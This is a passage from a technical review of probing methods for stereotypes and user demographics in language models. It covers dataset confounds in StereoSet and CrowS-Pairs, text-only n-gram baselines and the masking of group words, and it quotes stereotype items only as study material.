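Some StereoSet items put a group word in the attribute position. Ma and colleagues quote "The chess player was [asian/hispanic]", where the target is a profession and the changing word names an ethnic group. Masking "asian" and "hispanic" makes the two versions identical, as masking group words does in CrowS-Pairs. To choose a control, researchers therefore have to check which words change with the label in the items they use, rather than rely on the dataset's name.

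*Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kazi, 2024) provides some indirect evidence of the difference between the datasets. Kazi asked GPT-3.5 to choose among the options in each item, then used a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, to list the words most important to GPT-3.5's choices. For StereoSet, the top words for stereotypical choices included "poor", "rude", "violent" and "terrorist". For CrowS-Pairs, the top ten words for anti-stereotypical choices all suggest a group, and include "black", "gay", "women" and the name "Jamal".

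These lists describe GPT-3.5's choices, not the datasets' labels, so they cannot show how well a word predicts a label. "Black" is at the top of both CrowS-Pairs lists, stereotypical and anti-stereotypical, which suggests that a word's frequency has a large effect on its rank. Kazi acknowledges that the lists are hard to interpret because group names appear on both.

### Group–trait associations and group–label associations

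Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly datasets link groups to traits. They compiled a list of group words and a list of trait words, then counted how often a word from each list appeared within a few words of the other. For a group word g and a trait word t, pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often they appear together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(g, t) = log [P(g, t) / (P(g) P(t))].

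Weighting each pair's PMI by its probability and adding the results gives the mutual information for the whole dataset:

MI = Σ P(g, t) · PMI(g, t).

BOLD is a set of 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia that researchers use to study what models write about different groups. In a test with 58 group words and 178 trait words, knowing the group word gave an average of 0.983 bits of information about the trait word in cases where both appeared.

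The survey gives two very different figures for CrowS-Pairs. Its section on that dataset reports an average of 0.441 bits across combinations of group and trait categories, with the highest values being 1.04 bits for gender and personality and 0.92 for gender and behaviour. Its section on BOLD puts CrowS-Pairs at about 2.1 bits. The difference may come from averaging separate categories in one case and pooling all the words in the other, but the survey does not explain it, so neither figure is a safe basis for ranking the two datasets.

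Sparse counts also tend to make estimates of mutual information too high. Eight of the ten strongest pairs in BOLD occur four times or fewer. Zhang and colleagues recommend discounting or removing rare pairs.

The confound in a stereotype probe depends on the association between group words and labels, so even a perfect estimate of the association between group words and traits would not measure it. In a well-formed CrowS-Pairs item, each trait appears once with a disadvantaged group and once with an advantaged one. Knowing whether the group is disadvantaged therefore gives no information about the trait, but it gives 0.40 bits about the label. The survey's positive PMI figures are for individual groups, and they arise because workers wrote about different traits for different groups. The strongest pair is "Asian" and "poverty", with a PMI of 3.89.

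StereoSet shows the reverse. Its strongest pair is "Muslim" and "passive", with a PMI of 4.00, even though the design of the intrasentence items prevents a target word from predicting the label. A researcher who relied on this audit might remove "Muslim" from StereoSet, where it is balanced, and overlook the shortcut in CrowS-Pairs. Calculating PMI with stereotype labels instead of trait words is more useful. It requires only counts of each word under each label, and researchers can do it for attribute words as well as group words.

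Balancing a dataset can keep the pronoun and the occupation from each predicting the label on their own. WinoBias, a dataset about gender and occupations, pairs each of 40 occupations equally often with male and female pronouns. In one of its stereotypical sentences, a developer argues with a designer because "he" did not like the design. The anti-stereotypical version changes "he" to "she". For a job that people associate with women, the labels are reversed, so a probe has to use the pronoun and the occupation together to predict the label.

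### Flawed items and the StereoDetect redesign

A probe can also score badly because the labels are wrong. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) inventories pitfalls in fairness datasets, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Ma and colleagues cite its findings that some items are misclassified or do not express a stereotype, and that word substitution makes some sentences sound unnatural. Other problems are basic grammar and spelling errors, and items that combine several stereotypes.

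Nangia and colleagues had new annotators check 100 items from each dataset. A majority considered 80 of the CrowS-Pairs items valid, but only 62 of the StereoSet items. If the labels of the other 38% of StereoSet items were random, even a perfect reader could reach only 81% accuracy (62% plus half of 38%). The true ceiling for a probe is probably higher, since a disputed label is not necessarily random, but assuming a ceiling of 100% could make a probe look worse than it is.

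Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, found more faults while building a new dataset, StereoDetect. One StereoSet item describes Brahmin, a social class in India, as a country in the Middle East. Others attach the stereotype to a place instead of its people. Some faults create new lexical shortcuts. In one item, "All males like to fish" is followed by "Some girls like to fish also" only in the anti-stereotypical version, so "girls" appears under one label and not the other, although the item is supposed to be about males.

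StereoDetect represents a stereotype as a target group, a relation, an attribute, and the society in which people hold the belief. The relation matters because replacing "love" with "hate" can reverse a stereotype without changing the group or the attribute. Shejole and Bhattacharyya selected and rewrote StereoSet sentences to fit this scheme, and added stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people from the WinoQueer dataset.

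The most relevant change for probing is the addition of neutral sentences that name the group. The dataset has 9,112 sentences in five classes of similar size.

| Class | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Stereotype | 1,784 |
| Anti-stereotype | 1,821 |
| Neutral, with a group word | 1,831 |
| Neutral, without a group word | 1,876 |
| Bias, with or without a group word | 1,800 |

A rule that labels a sentence a stereotype whenever it names a group would be right for only about a third of the sentences in the first three classes. Shejole and Bhattacharyya tested detectors trained on older data. One, trained on data from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, labelled "My dog is cute" a gender stereotype. Another, trained on an extended version of that data, labelled both "Man went to the mosque" and "Humans eat food" as stereotypes. Group words may explain the mosque example, but they cannot explain the other two.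 The more general problem is probably that the detectors were trained on too few ordinary sentences.

StereoDetect may introduce new shortcuts. Its neutral facts, on subjects such as currencies, sex ratios and average incomes, come from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o produced false versions of them. A probe could separate these from stereotypes by their encyclopedic style. GPT-4o also wrote the anti-stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, from a prompt that asked for "empowering and positive affirmations" and gave an example with words such as "resilient" and "confident".

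The results are consistent with a shortcut of this kind. Shejole and Bhattacharyya fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on the task instead of probing it, and the model reached an F1 score of 1.00 for both stereotypes and anti-stereotypes about sexual orientation. For gender, where the sentences came from StereoSet, the scores were 0.86 and 0.84. The examples for sexual orientation may be clearer, but a perfect score on machine-written opposites should be compared with a word-count baseline before it is attributed to an understanding of stereotypes.

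### Crossing each statement with many groups

The Social Bias Probing dataset separates groups from traits more fully by removing the subject from each stereotype statement and combining the rest with many identities. For instance, "Women are bad at driving" would become "are bad at driving", which could be combined with "men", "Muslims" or "elderly people". Because every identity can appear with the same statements, differences in how a model treats identities no longer depend on crowdworkers having written about different traits for different groups.

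Whether this also removes the confound from a probe depends on the labels. If a researcher gives every version the label of the original statement, "bad at driving" always counts as stereotypical. The group words then provide no information about the label, but the statement alone determines it, so a probe can predict the label without using the group. The dataset would have the same leak as StereoSet, but a stronger one.

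If annotators instead judge each combination, the label can depend on how the group and statement fit together. Suppose there are ten groups and ten statements, and each statement is a stereotype about a different group. Crossing them gives 100 sentences, of which 10 are stereotypical. Every group and every statement appears in exactly one of those 10, so neither predicts the label on its own. This extends the four-sentence design to more groups, but it makes accuracy a poor measure, since a classifier that labels every sentence non-stereotypical is right 90% of the time. AUC avoids this problem. Real stereotypes are less evenly distributed, and a group with many of them would again help predict the label.

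### Attention-head probes in BERT, RoBERTa and T5

Ma and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to locate stereotypes inside language models, and later work has built on it. They examined BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes each of T5 and Flan-T5, all of which are now old and small. They froze each model's encoder and trained a shallow classifier on top to label single sentences as stereotypical or not. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing in three of their four datasets, and trained on the development set for the fourth, WinoBias.

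They labelled CrowS-Pairs by taking the more stereotypical sentence from each pair that expresses a stereotype and the less stereotypical sentence from each pair that violates one. By the dataset's definitions, both kinds of sentence are about disadvantaged groups, so the rule that scored 85.5% earlier no longer separates the labels. But if they used all the pairs, there would be 1,290 stereotypical sentences and only 218 anti-stereotypical ones, and a classifier that always predicts "stereotypical" would score 85.5% on accuracy, the metric they use.

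Group words can still help a probe predict the label a little under this labelling, because they can reveal the category, and the share of anti-stereotypical sentences varies by category. About 39% of the gender sentences are anti-stereotypical, compared with 5% of those about disability.

They also built a fourth dataset, ImplicitStereo, in which the context implies the stereotype. ChatGPT wrote stereotypical remarks about 17 groups and then rewrote them without the stereotype. Manual checks left 416 stereotypical sentences and 374 rewrites. In one pair, a speaker calls a Muslim's wish to become a chemist "an interesting choice" in the stereotypical version and "a fascinating career path" in the rewrite. Both versions contain "Muslim", so the group word does not distinguish them. However, ChatGPT's rewrites may share a recognisable tone, like the machine-written sentences in StereoDetect.

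To find where the classifier got its information, Ma and colleagues estimated the contribution of each attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. They added the heads in random order, recorded how much each one changed accuracy, and averaged over 250 orders. This average approximates the head's Shapley value:

S_i = average of [v(earlier heads and i) − v(earlier heads)].

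Here v is the accuracy with only the listed heads active. The top 15% to 30% of heads accounted for most of the performance. In BERT and RoBERTa, the most useful heads were generally in layers 9 to 12, which Ma and colleagues expected because they consider stereotypes abstract and associate the upper layers with abstract meaning.

Shapley values divide up the classifier's accuracy, including any part that comes from individual words. If a head helps because it carries "terrorist" to the position the classifier reads, it is credited with detecting stereotypes. Ma and colleagues showed that their results for BERT were stable across random seeds, sample sizes and probing settings. None of these changes affects the relationship between words and labels, so a lexical shortcut would be stable too. They also found that a head's contribution can vary between datasets. Different shortcuts in each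 dataset could explain this, but the datasets also contain different stereotypes.

The method could supply a partial lexical control. The Shapley values of all the heads add up to v(all heads) − v(no heads). With no heads active, no information moves between words, but each word's own vector still passes through the layers. If the classifier averages over all positions, v(no heads) measures how well it performs using the words in isolation. Reporting that number would separate the contribution of attention from that of the vocabulary. This control would not work for a classifier that uses only a special first token, since nothing from the sentence would reach that token.

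### The 2026 replication on GPT-2 and Llama

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (April 2026) adapted this approach to two left-to-right models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. It used 4,229 pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from StereoSet. About half were intrasentence items. The rest were intersentence items, which offer alternative sentences to follow a short context, so the two sentences in a pair can differ by more than one word.

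The study max-pooled the outputs of each attention head in every layer, which gave 9,216 numbers per sentence in GPT-2 and 32,768 in Llama. It then joined the vectors for the two sentences in random order. The probe, a neural network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, had to identify which sentence was the stereotypical one. It reached about 73% accuracy on GPT-2 and 80% on Llama, where chance is 50%.

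The intrasentence items keep the target group the same in both sentences, so the probe usually cannot succeed from the group word alone. It can still compare the two attribute words and choose the more negative one. The study did not mask any words or train a classifier on word counts, but it did train one on GPT-2's lookup vectors (embeddings), which is a useful partial check.

That classifier reached 73.4%, about the same as the probe on all of GPT-2's attention heads. A classifier trained only on the vectors for word positions reached 52.3%, so the higher score depended on which words appeared rather than on their positions. The result varied by category.

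| Category | Accuracy from GPT-2's word embeddings |
|---|---|
| Race | 78.0% |
| Profession | 71.1% |
| Gender | 66.3% |
| Religion | 63.4% |
| Overall | 73.4% |

The study concludes that stereotypes are already present in the embeddings and that the model inherits its bias from them. A more cautious reading is that StereoSet's words predict its labels. The embedding for "dirty" is the same whether the sentence is about Hispanic people or a kitchen floor. The classifier could learn which combinations of groups and attributes are stereotypical, but it could also learn that "dirty" is usually the stereotypical option, and the embedding result does not show which it learned.

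Embeddings also differ from word counts as a baseline because they come from GPT-2's own training, which tends to give related words similar vectors. A classifier trained on examples containing "violent" may therefore also recognise "aggressive", whereas a word-count classifier would need both words in its training data. The 73.4% may be higher than a baseline built from the text alone would reach, and some of it may reflect what GPT-2 learned about individual words. The baseline does exclude any contribution from the model's processing of words in context.

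By this measure, GPT-2's attention heads add nothing to accuracy. They could still contain information that the embeddings lack. Conditional probing with the embeddings as the baseline would test this. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the embedding classifier used averages and the main probe used maxima.

Llama's 80% is harder to interpret because the study reports no embedding result for that model. The score is 6.6 points above GPT-2's embedding baseline of 73.4%, which is probably more than sampling error, since the standard error would be about 1.5 points if a fifth of the pairs were held out. But Llama's embeddings are larger and come from much more training data, so they might also score above that baseline. The improvement could come from better use of context, better word vectors or both.

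The study does not report how it split the pairs between training and testing, and this could affect every score. The pairs come from the development portion of StereoSet, which has only about 80 target groups, with roughly 50 pairs for each. A random split would put pairs about the same group on both sides. The probe could then learn which attributes go with "Muslim" in this dataset and recognise them in the test set. The study also tuned the probe's design, and if it did so on the test data, the final scores would be too high.

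Its search for individual "stereotype neurons" in GPT-2 has a more direct lexical problem. For each intrasentence item, it measured the activation a of every neuron on the stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unrelated words, and calculated

score = 0.5 · a(stereotypical) / a(anti-stereotypical) + 0.5 · a(stereotypical) / a(unrelated).

These are three different words, so any neuron that responds to one of them more than the others can get a high score, even if its response has nothing to do with stereotypes. The ratio also becomes very large when an activation in the denominator is close to zero. The highest score was about 710,000, for a neuron in the eighth of GPT-2's 12 layers and the target word "gentlemen".

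For gender, the average score was 19.9 in the embeddings, compared with 14.5 in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and 4.1 in the attention heads. The model has not yet combined any words at the embeddings, so word identity alone can produce scores this high. Showing that a neuron responds to a stereotype would require comparing its activation on the same attribute word after different groups, such as "dirty" after "Hispanic" and after "Norwegian".

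## Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text

In StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the design of each item shows which words change with the label. In ordinary text, a researcher cannot list these words in advance, because thousands of words in a long conversation could be clues to an attribute such as the user's age. A text-only baseline, which is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, finds them automatically. It uses only word or character counts, with no access to the language model, and its test score estimates the score that a probe has to beat. Such baselines match a well-known set of probes for user demographics, but some other probes of social attributes score well above them.

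### Building the baseline

The classifier's features are usually n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words or characters. "Retired teacher" contains two word 1-grams and one word 2-gram. Character n-grams let the classifier connect related forms such as "pension" and "pensioner", which are separate features as whole words but both contain "pens". They also capture spelling and punctuation.

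In raw counts, common words such as "the" produce the largest numbers. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying a term's count in a text by a measure of its rarity:

weight(t, d) = count(t, d) × log(N / df(t)).

N is the number of training texts and df(t) is the number of them that contain the term t. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of 0, and one that occurs in 2% of them gets a weight of log 50 ≈ 3.9 each time it appears. A logistic regression then learns one coefficient for each n-gram.

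The baseline and the probe should use the same texts, labels and split between training and test data. For conversations, Garg uses word 1–2-grams and character 2–4-grams with TF-IDF weights. The procedure sets aside 20% of the training data to choose between a linear classifier and three nonlinear ones, then scores the chosen classifier once on the test data. Choosing on the test data would inflate the baseline's accuracy and make the probe look worse by comparison. The same rule should apply to the probe, but researchers often choose its layer using the same data on which they report its accuracy.

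Both scores also need confidence intervals, because test sets are often small. An accuracy of 92% on 480 texts has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 90% to 94%. Most researchers estimate these intervals with a bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recompute the score. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range covering the middle 95% of the scores.

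Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, offer a good model for this comparison, although their labels are not social attributes. Their probes predict what a user's request requires of an AI system, such as looking something up or changing a booking. They resample whole families of related requests in the test set, because near-duplicates are not independent evidence. They also resample the difference between two classifiers on each request, which gives a more precise comparison than two separate intervals. Suppose a probe scores 94% and a baseline 92% on the same 480 texts, and exactly one of them is right on 24 texts. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.0 point, compared with 1.6 if the scores are treated as coming from separate test sets.

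### Why a weak baseline flatters the probe

Any pattern in the wording that the baseline misses adds to the probe's apparent advantage. Choo and colleagues trained three baselines on the same 1,600 requests as their probes. A bag-of-words model with word 1–2-grams labelled 83.3% of the test requests correctly. Adding character 3–5-grams and tuning the penalty on large weights raised this to 86.0%. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0%, which is 10.8 points above the first of these baselines and 8.0 above the second.

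A more elaborate baseline can be weaker than a simpler one. Their third baseline used E5, a separate neural network that turns a sentence into one vector, and scored 84.1%, below the n-grams. Sentence vectors can lose details of wording that n-grams preserve, so it is safer to report several baselines and compare the probe with the best.

A baseline can also fall below chance when the training and test data differ. Garg trained a text classifier to judge statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements that one number is smaller. The cues reversed, and the classifier scored 0%. A published probe on Llama-2-13B scored 7% on the same transfer, which is better than the baseline but far worse than guessing, so probes have to be compared with chance as well.

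Because of these problems, a text-only baseline that matches a probe supports a firmer conclusion than a probe that scores higher than the baseline. A better baseline might close the gap in the second case, but in the first it could only reinforce the conclusion that the probe's score shows nothing beyond the text.

### Reading a user's attributes from a conversation

Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B. Their reading probes use the last token of an appended sentence about the user. Their control probes, designed to steer the chatbot's replies, use the last token of the user's final message. In October 2026, Garg trained text-only classifiers on the conversations Chen and colleagues had released.

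| Attribute | Always naming the most common class | Reading probe | Control probe | Text-only baseline (95% interval) | Baseline on the user's turns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.98 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.95 |

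Every reading probe's accuracy lies within the baseline's interval, and every control probe scores below the baseline. A linear classifier on n-grams does at least as well as the nonlinear ones in every case. Counting words and letter sequences therefore gives about the same accuracy as the probes, so their accuracy is weaker evidence of an internal "user model" than it first appeared.

The way Chen and colleagues produced the conversations explains much of this. For a male user, they prompted the role-playing model to "make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender". A model that follows this instruction will fill the conversation with cues to gender.

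Some of these cues may come more from the role-play than from the attribute. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the users' ages from the conversations, it agreed with the assigned label in 88% of cases, while the n-gram classifier reached 98%. GPT-4 is far better at understanding text, but it had not trained on these labels, whereas the classifier could learn how the role-playing models typically write a "child" or an "adolescent". Most of GPT-4's disagreements were between neighbouring age groups, where having learned these habits would help most. The age probe also scored 98%, so it probably benefited from the same regularities. There was no such gap for the other attributes, where GPT-4 agreed with 93% of the gender labels and 95% of the socioeconomic status labels.

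The two classifiers were not tested on the same conversations, because Garg used the published probe scores and a new random split. For gender, the probe's two-point lead has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +5 points. A five-point lead would eliminate more than half of the baseline's eight-point error, so the gender probe may still add something. However, Chen and colleagues report the best validation accuracy across all layers, which tends to overstate a probe's score, and Garg's baselines had no such advantage.

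The baseline classifier scores almost the same on the simulated user's turns alone as on the full conversations, so it does not need the chatbot's replies to predict the label. Those replies could have given the label away, for instance by suggesting a retirement hobby, because the role-playing model wrote both sides.

#### Changing the model that wrote the conversations

GPT-3.5 wrote some of the conversations and Llama-2-Chat wrote the others. Garg also trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, which Garg takes as a sign that the classifier relies partly on the generating model's style. The scores within each source suggest a smaller role for style.

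| Attribute | GPT-3.5 only | Llama-2-Chat only | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The released data contain no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education. For gender, a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations scores only one point higher than one trained on GPT-3.5's. Most of the fall from 0.95 therefore comes from the test conversations, whose wording reveals gender less clearly. Training on GPT-3.5's conversations instead of Llama-2-Chat's lowers the score by five points for age and seven for socioeconomic status, and these drops are better evidence that style affects the classifier. These figures are approximate, since the number of training conversations also differs.

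The Llama-2-Chat conversations about gender would make the best test of the original claim. The text-only baseline scores 0.77 on them, so a probe could improve on it by up to 23 points, compared with eight in the pooled data. A probe that scored 0.90 on these conversations would add information that n-grams miss. The published accuracies pool both sources, so they don't show whether the probe beats the baseline on these conversations.

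#### What the audit leaves open

Garg concludes from the audit only that the published accuracies cannot establish that LLaMa2Chat has a user model, not that it lacks one. A model could represent its user in detail, but probe accuracy could not demonstrate this on conversations whose text gives the answer away. The steering experiments by Chen and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, which a text-only baseline does not address.

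Garg suggests testing on data whose wording does not cue the attribute. Taken literally, this would lower the best achievable accuracy and leave the probe no room to outperform the text-only classifier. A workable test needs text containing signs of the attribute that a knowledgeable reader can interpret but that a classifier cannot learn from the training examples.

Comparing a probe with a text classifier can support a claim about a representation as well as undermine one. Garg's audit includes two cases that support such a claim. In the first, researchers had trained probes to distinguish true from false statements about the sizes of numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translations. The published probes scored 0.97, while a text classifier trained and tested in the same way scored 0.49, which is chance. In the second, probes located places on a world map. They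 explained 88% to 91% of the variance in location, while letter sequences in the place names explained 61%.

### Probes that score above the text

#### Whether demographic information bears on a decision

*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, provides a more favourable case. It uses 903 prompts, written by language models, that ask for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. Every prompt mentions demographic information, either as an incidental administrative detail or in wording that subtly suggests it should affect the decision. The same group word can appear in both kinds of prompt, so its presence alone does not determine the label.

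The study trained linear probes on prompts from one generating model and tested them on prompts from another. This makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising patterns specific to one generator.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.93 |
| Bag of words | 0.82 |
| Vectors from separate, frozen transformers | 0.71–0.72 |

The probe's score is about 60% of the way from the bag-of-words classifier's score to perfect ranking. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the probe and the classifier. If half the prompts were in the test set, the standard error of the 0.82 score would be about two points. The result held for both Llama and Qwen models.

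The probe's lead depends on the choice of baseline, and would have been 21 points instead of 11 against the frozen vectors alone. The bag of words may also be too weak for this task, because single-word counts don't capture phrases such as "for our records" or "given her background", which create the framing. A classifier with word 2-grams and 3-grams would be a better test. The study concludes that the signal is "not fully reducible to surface lexical cues", but leaves open whether it matches human judgments of implicit bias.

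#### How a model arranges demographic groups

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) measures distances between groups instead of training a classifier to label them. It tests whether the language model Mistral-7B places groups close together when their members hold similar opinions. Each group is defined by a pair of attributes, such as Asian and Hindu or aged 30–49 and Democrat. Robbani calculated the real distance between two groups from their answers to surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. This distance reflects how much probability has to move along the answer scale, and how far, on average, to turn one group's answers into the other's.

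To measure distances in the model, Robbani wrote short prompts that state a respondent's two attributes, took the hidden vectors at the last token and calculated the cosine distance between each pair of groups. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between these distances and the survey distances. One attention head in the 11th layer had a clear correlation in all six attribute pairings.

The lexical confound is different here. The prompts within a pairing differ only in the words for the two attributes. If similar words tend to name groups with similar opinions, the model could match the surveys by copying word similarity. For example, "high school graduate" is closer in wording to "college graduate" than to "postgraduate", and the first two groups may also be closer in opinion.

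Robbani therefore measured word similarity with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and removed its contribution with a partial correlation. If h stands for the head's distances, s for the survey distances and w for the word distances, then

ρ(h, s | w) = [ρ(h, s) − ρ(h, w) ρ(s, w)] / √[(1 − ρ(h, w)²)(1 − ρ(s, w)²)].

The result is the correlation between the head and the surveys after accounting for the part of each that word similarity predicts.

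| Attribute pairing | Head and surveys | Words and surveys | Head and surveys, adjusted for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Race and party | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Race and ideology | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Race and religion | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

In five of the six pairings, the adjusted correlation remains between 0.35 and 0.59. For race and religion, it is 0.23, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The adjustment has its largest effect on education and income, whose categories have a natural order that the wording reflects. The three correlations for that pairing imply that the head's distances and the word distances correlate at about 0.8, so the head's map of education and income largely reflects the wording.

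The MiniLM control is stricter than an n-gram control in one respect, because MiniLM is a trained language model and can represent differently spelled words as related in meaning. The partial correlation removes that information too. Robbani notes that a stronger encoder could lower the adjusted scores further.

There may also be a simpler explanation. The word baseline averages the vectors for the two attributes, so it weights them equally. If party predicts opinions much better than religion does, a head that responds strongly to party words and weakly to religious ones would match the surveys better than the baseline, even without representing in detail what each group believes. Adding one variable for whether two groups share a party and another for whether they share a religion would show how much of the 0.59 comes from this difference in weighting.

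The prompts name the groups, so Robbani's result is about groups mentioned in a text, not a writer's group that the model has to infer. Adjusting for word similarity is a better control for this kind of result than removing the names.

#### Intention, blame and responsibility

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied judgments about people in short stories. They probed for five properties that psychologists link to blame, including whether a person acted intentionally, could have foreseen the harm or had a duty to prevent it. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to strike. The platoon leader and a soldier know that workers are inside one of them, but the general does not. The strike injures the workers.

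Yu and colleagues randomised names and genders and varied the phrasing in the stories they built from templates, so that these details would not predict the labels. They also tested each probe on a type of setting absent from its training data. Their lexical control was a logistic regression on TF-IDF character 3–5-grams from the story, trained and tested on the same splits as the probe.

The probes beat the lexical control, a classifier that sees only the text, across most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues do not report the same for the two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance in all five models, so of these two controls, only the lexical one separated the larger models from the smaller ones.

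The larger models' advantage is hard to interpret because the probe has access to information that the control lacks. The probe uses the hidden state just before the model gives its judgment, after the model has written out its reasoning. That reasoning might include the words "the general did not know about the workers", which the probe could detect. The n-gram classifier has only the original story, and giving it the reasoning as well would make the comparison fairer. Yu and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and these are a more suitable comparison for a baseline that uses the story alone.

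The other difference is that the control has no information about which character the question concerns. Its features come from the story, which is the same for every character, but the labels differ between characters. It therefore gives the general and the soldier the same answer about foreknowledge, and at least one of those answers is wrong. Within that story, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases, cannot exceed 50%. A baseline that also used the question, or used only the sentences that mention the character, would be harder to beat.

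### What a margin over n-grams proves

A probe that outperforms an n-gram classifier has information the classifier lacks, but that information may be only the meanings of individual words. For example, a probe trained on texts containing "pension" may also respond to "annuity", whereas an n-gram classifier can use "annuity" only if that word also appeared in its training data.

Suppose each conversation contains exactly one word that indicates whether the user is old or young, and in 60% of the test conversations that word also occurs in the training data. An n-gram classifier gets those conversations right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 80% (60% plus half of 40%). A probe that can match every new word to a similar familiar one scores 100%. The 20-point margin reflects knowledge of vocabulary from the language model's training, and it could arise without the model inferring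 the user's age.

This kind of margin shrinks as the training data grow, because fewer test words are new. That may partly explain why the studies in this section disagree. Garg had between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute, with an average of 7.5 turns, so the n-gram classifier could learn many words that indicate the attribute. The framing study had only 903 prompts. Repeating its comparison with more prompts would show whether the 11-point margin persists. If the bag-of-words classifier then matches the probe, the probe's advantage came mainly from handling words that the classifier had not seen in training.

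The increasingly rich baselines that Garg recommends can help to narrow down the source of a margin.

| Baseline | What it can use | What could still give a probe an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Group words only | Names of groups | Any other telling word |
| All word counts | Every word in the training data | Phrases, word order and new words |
| Word and character n-grams | Short phrases, spelling and shared word parts | Words with similar meanings and distant combinations |
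| Averaged word vectors | Similarity between words | Word order and context |
| Another model's sentence vectors | Some meaning in context | Anything that model discards |

Averaged word vectors address the "annuity" problem directly, and in the GPT-2 study described earlier, a classifier using them matched the probe. A match from a sentence encoder is harder to interpret because the encoder may also have learned to represent the attribute. In that case, the match would show that the information is not special to the model under study, but not that it is merely lexical.

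Even if the probe beat every baseline in the table, it might still rely on something that usually accompanies the claimed attribute rather than on the attribute itself. Choo and colleagues tested this with 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. One is a question about how many cables are listed in a report called "Current Stock". The title suggests that the system has to check an inventory, but it doesn't, because the request already includes the number.

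| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character n-grams | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from about 7–9 points to 20–24, which is good evidence that they use more than the wording the baselines rely on. But the probes' accuracy fell by 30 to 34 points. A probe can clearly beat n-grams and still depend heavily on surface cues. The ordinary test set did not reveal this dependence because the cues and the labels usually agreed.

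A similar test for a user's age could include a teenager who asks about pensions for a school project and a retired teacher who asks about a video game. A probe that tracks topics would get both ages wrong. To track the user instead, it would need to give more weight to the school project and the retirement than to pensions and video games.

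## Deleting, masking and replacing the group words

A text-only baseline measures how well all the words in a text together predict the label. To find out how much of a probe's score depends on the group words, researchers edit those words out and measure the score again. The new score is easy to misread, since a probe can fail on masked text even though the model represents the stereotype, or succeed because a remaining word such as "dirty" gives the label away. Running the text-only baseline on the masked text too can distinguish most of these cases.

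### The procedure

1. List the words and phrases that identify a group.
2. Delete each one from the texts, or replace it with a placeholder or a neutral noun.
3. Run the language model on the edited texts to compute new hidden states.
4. Train a new probe on them, with the same labels and the same split between training and test data as before.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with random words of similar frequency instead of the group words, and compare the two falls in score.

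#### Building the word list

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) gives two ways to classify expressions that refer to a group, and both help in building the list. The first is whether the expression is negative, neutral or positive ("the female heroes"). The second is whether it refers to a whole group ("men"), part of one ("women in science") or an individual ("the black girl", "Lotta"). A list of ordinary group nouns would miss "Lotta".

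Slurs need separate treatment because a slur both names a group and expresses contempt for it. A researcher can first replace the slur with the group's neutral name, then mask that name. If the probe's score falls after the replacement, the probe was using the contempt and not only the group's identity.

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) removed names by matching each applicant's name in the text and by using software that recognises names automatically. It also removed email addresses and web links, which often contain names. It then removed gendered job titles such as "waitress", then hobbies, and finally the words that best predicted gender. The last two steps go beyond group words. If a researcher keeps deleting predictive words, every classifier will eventually fall to chance, whatever the model represents.

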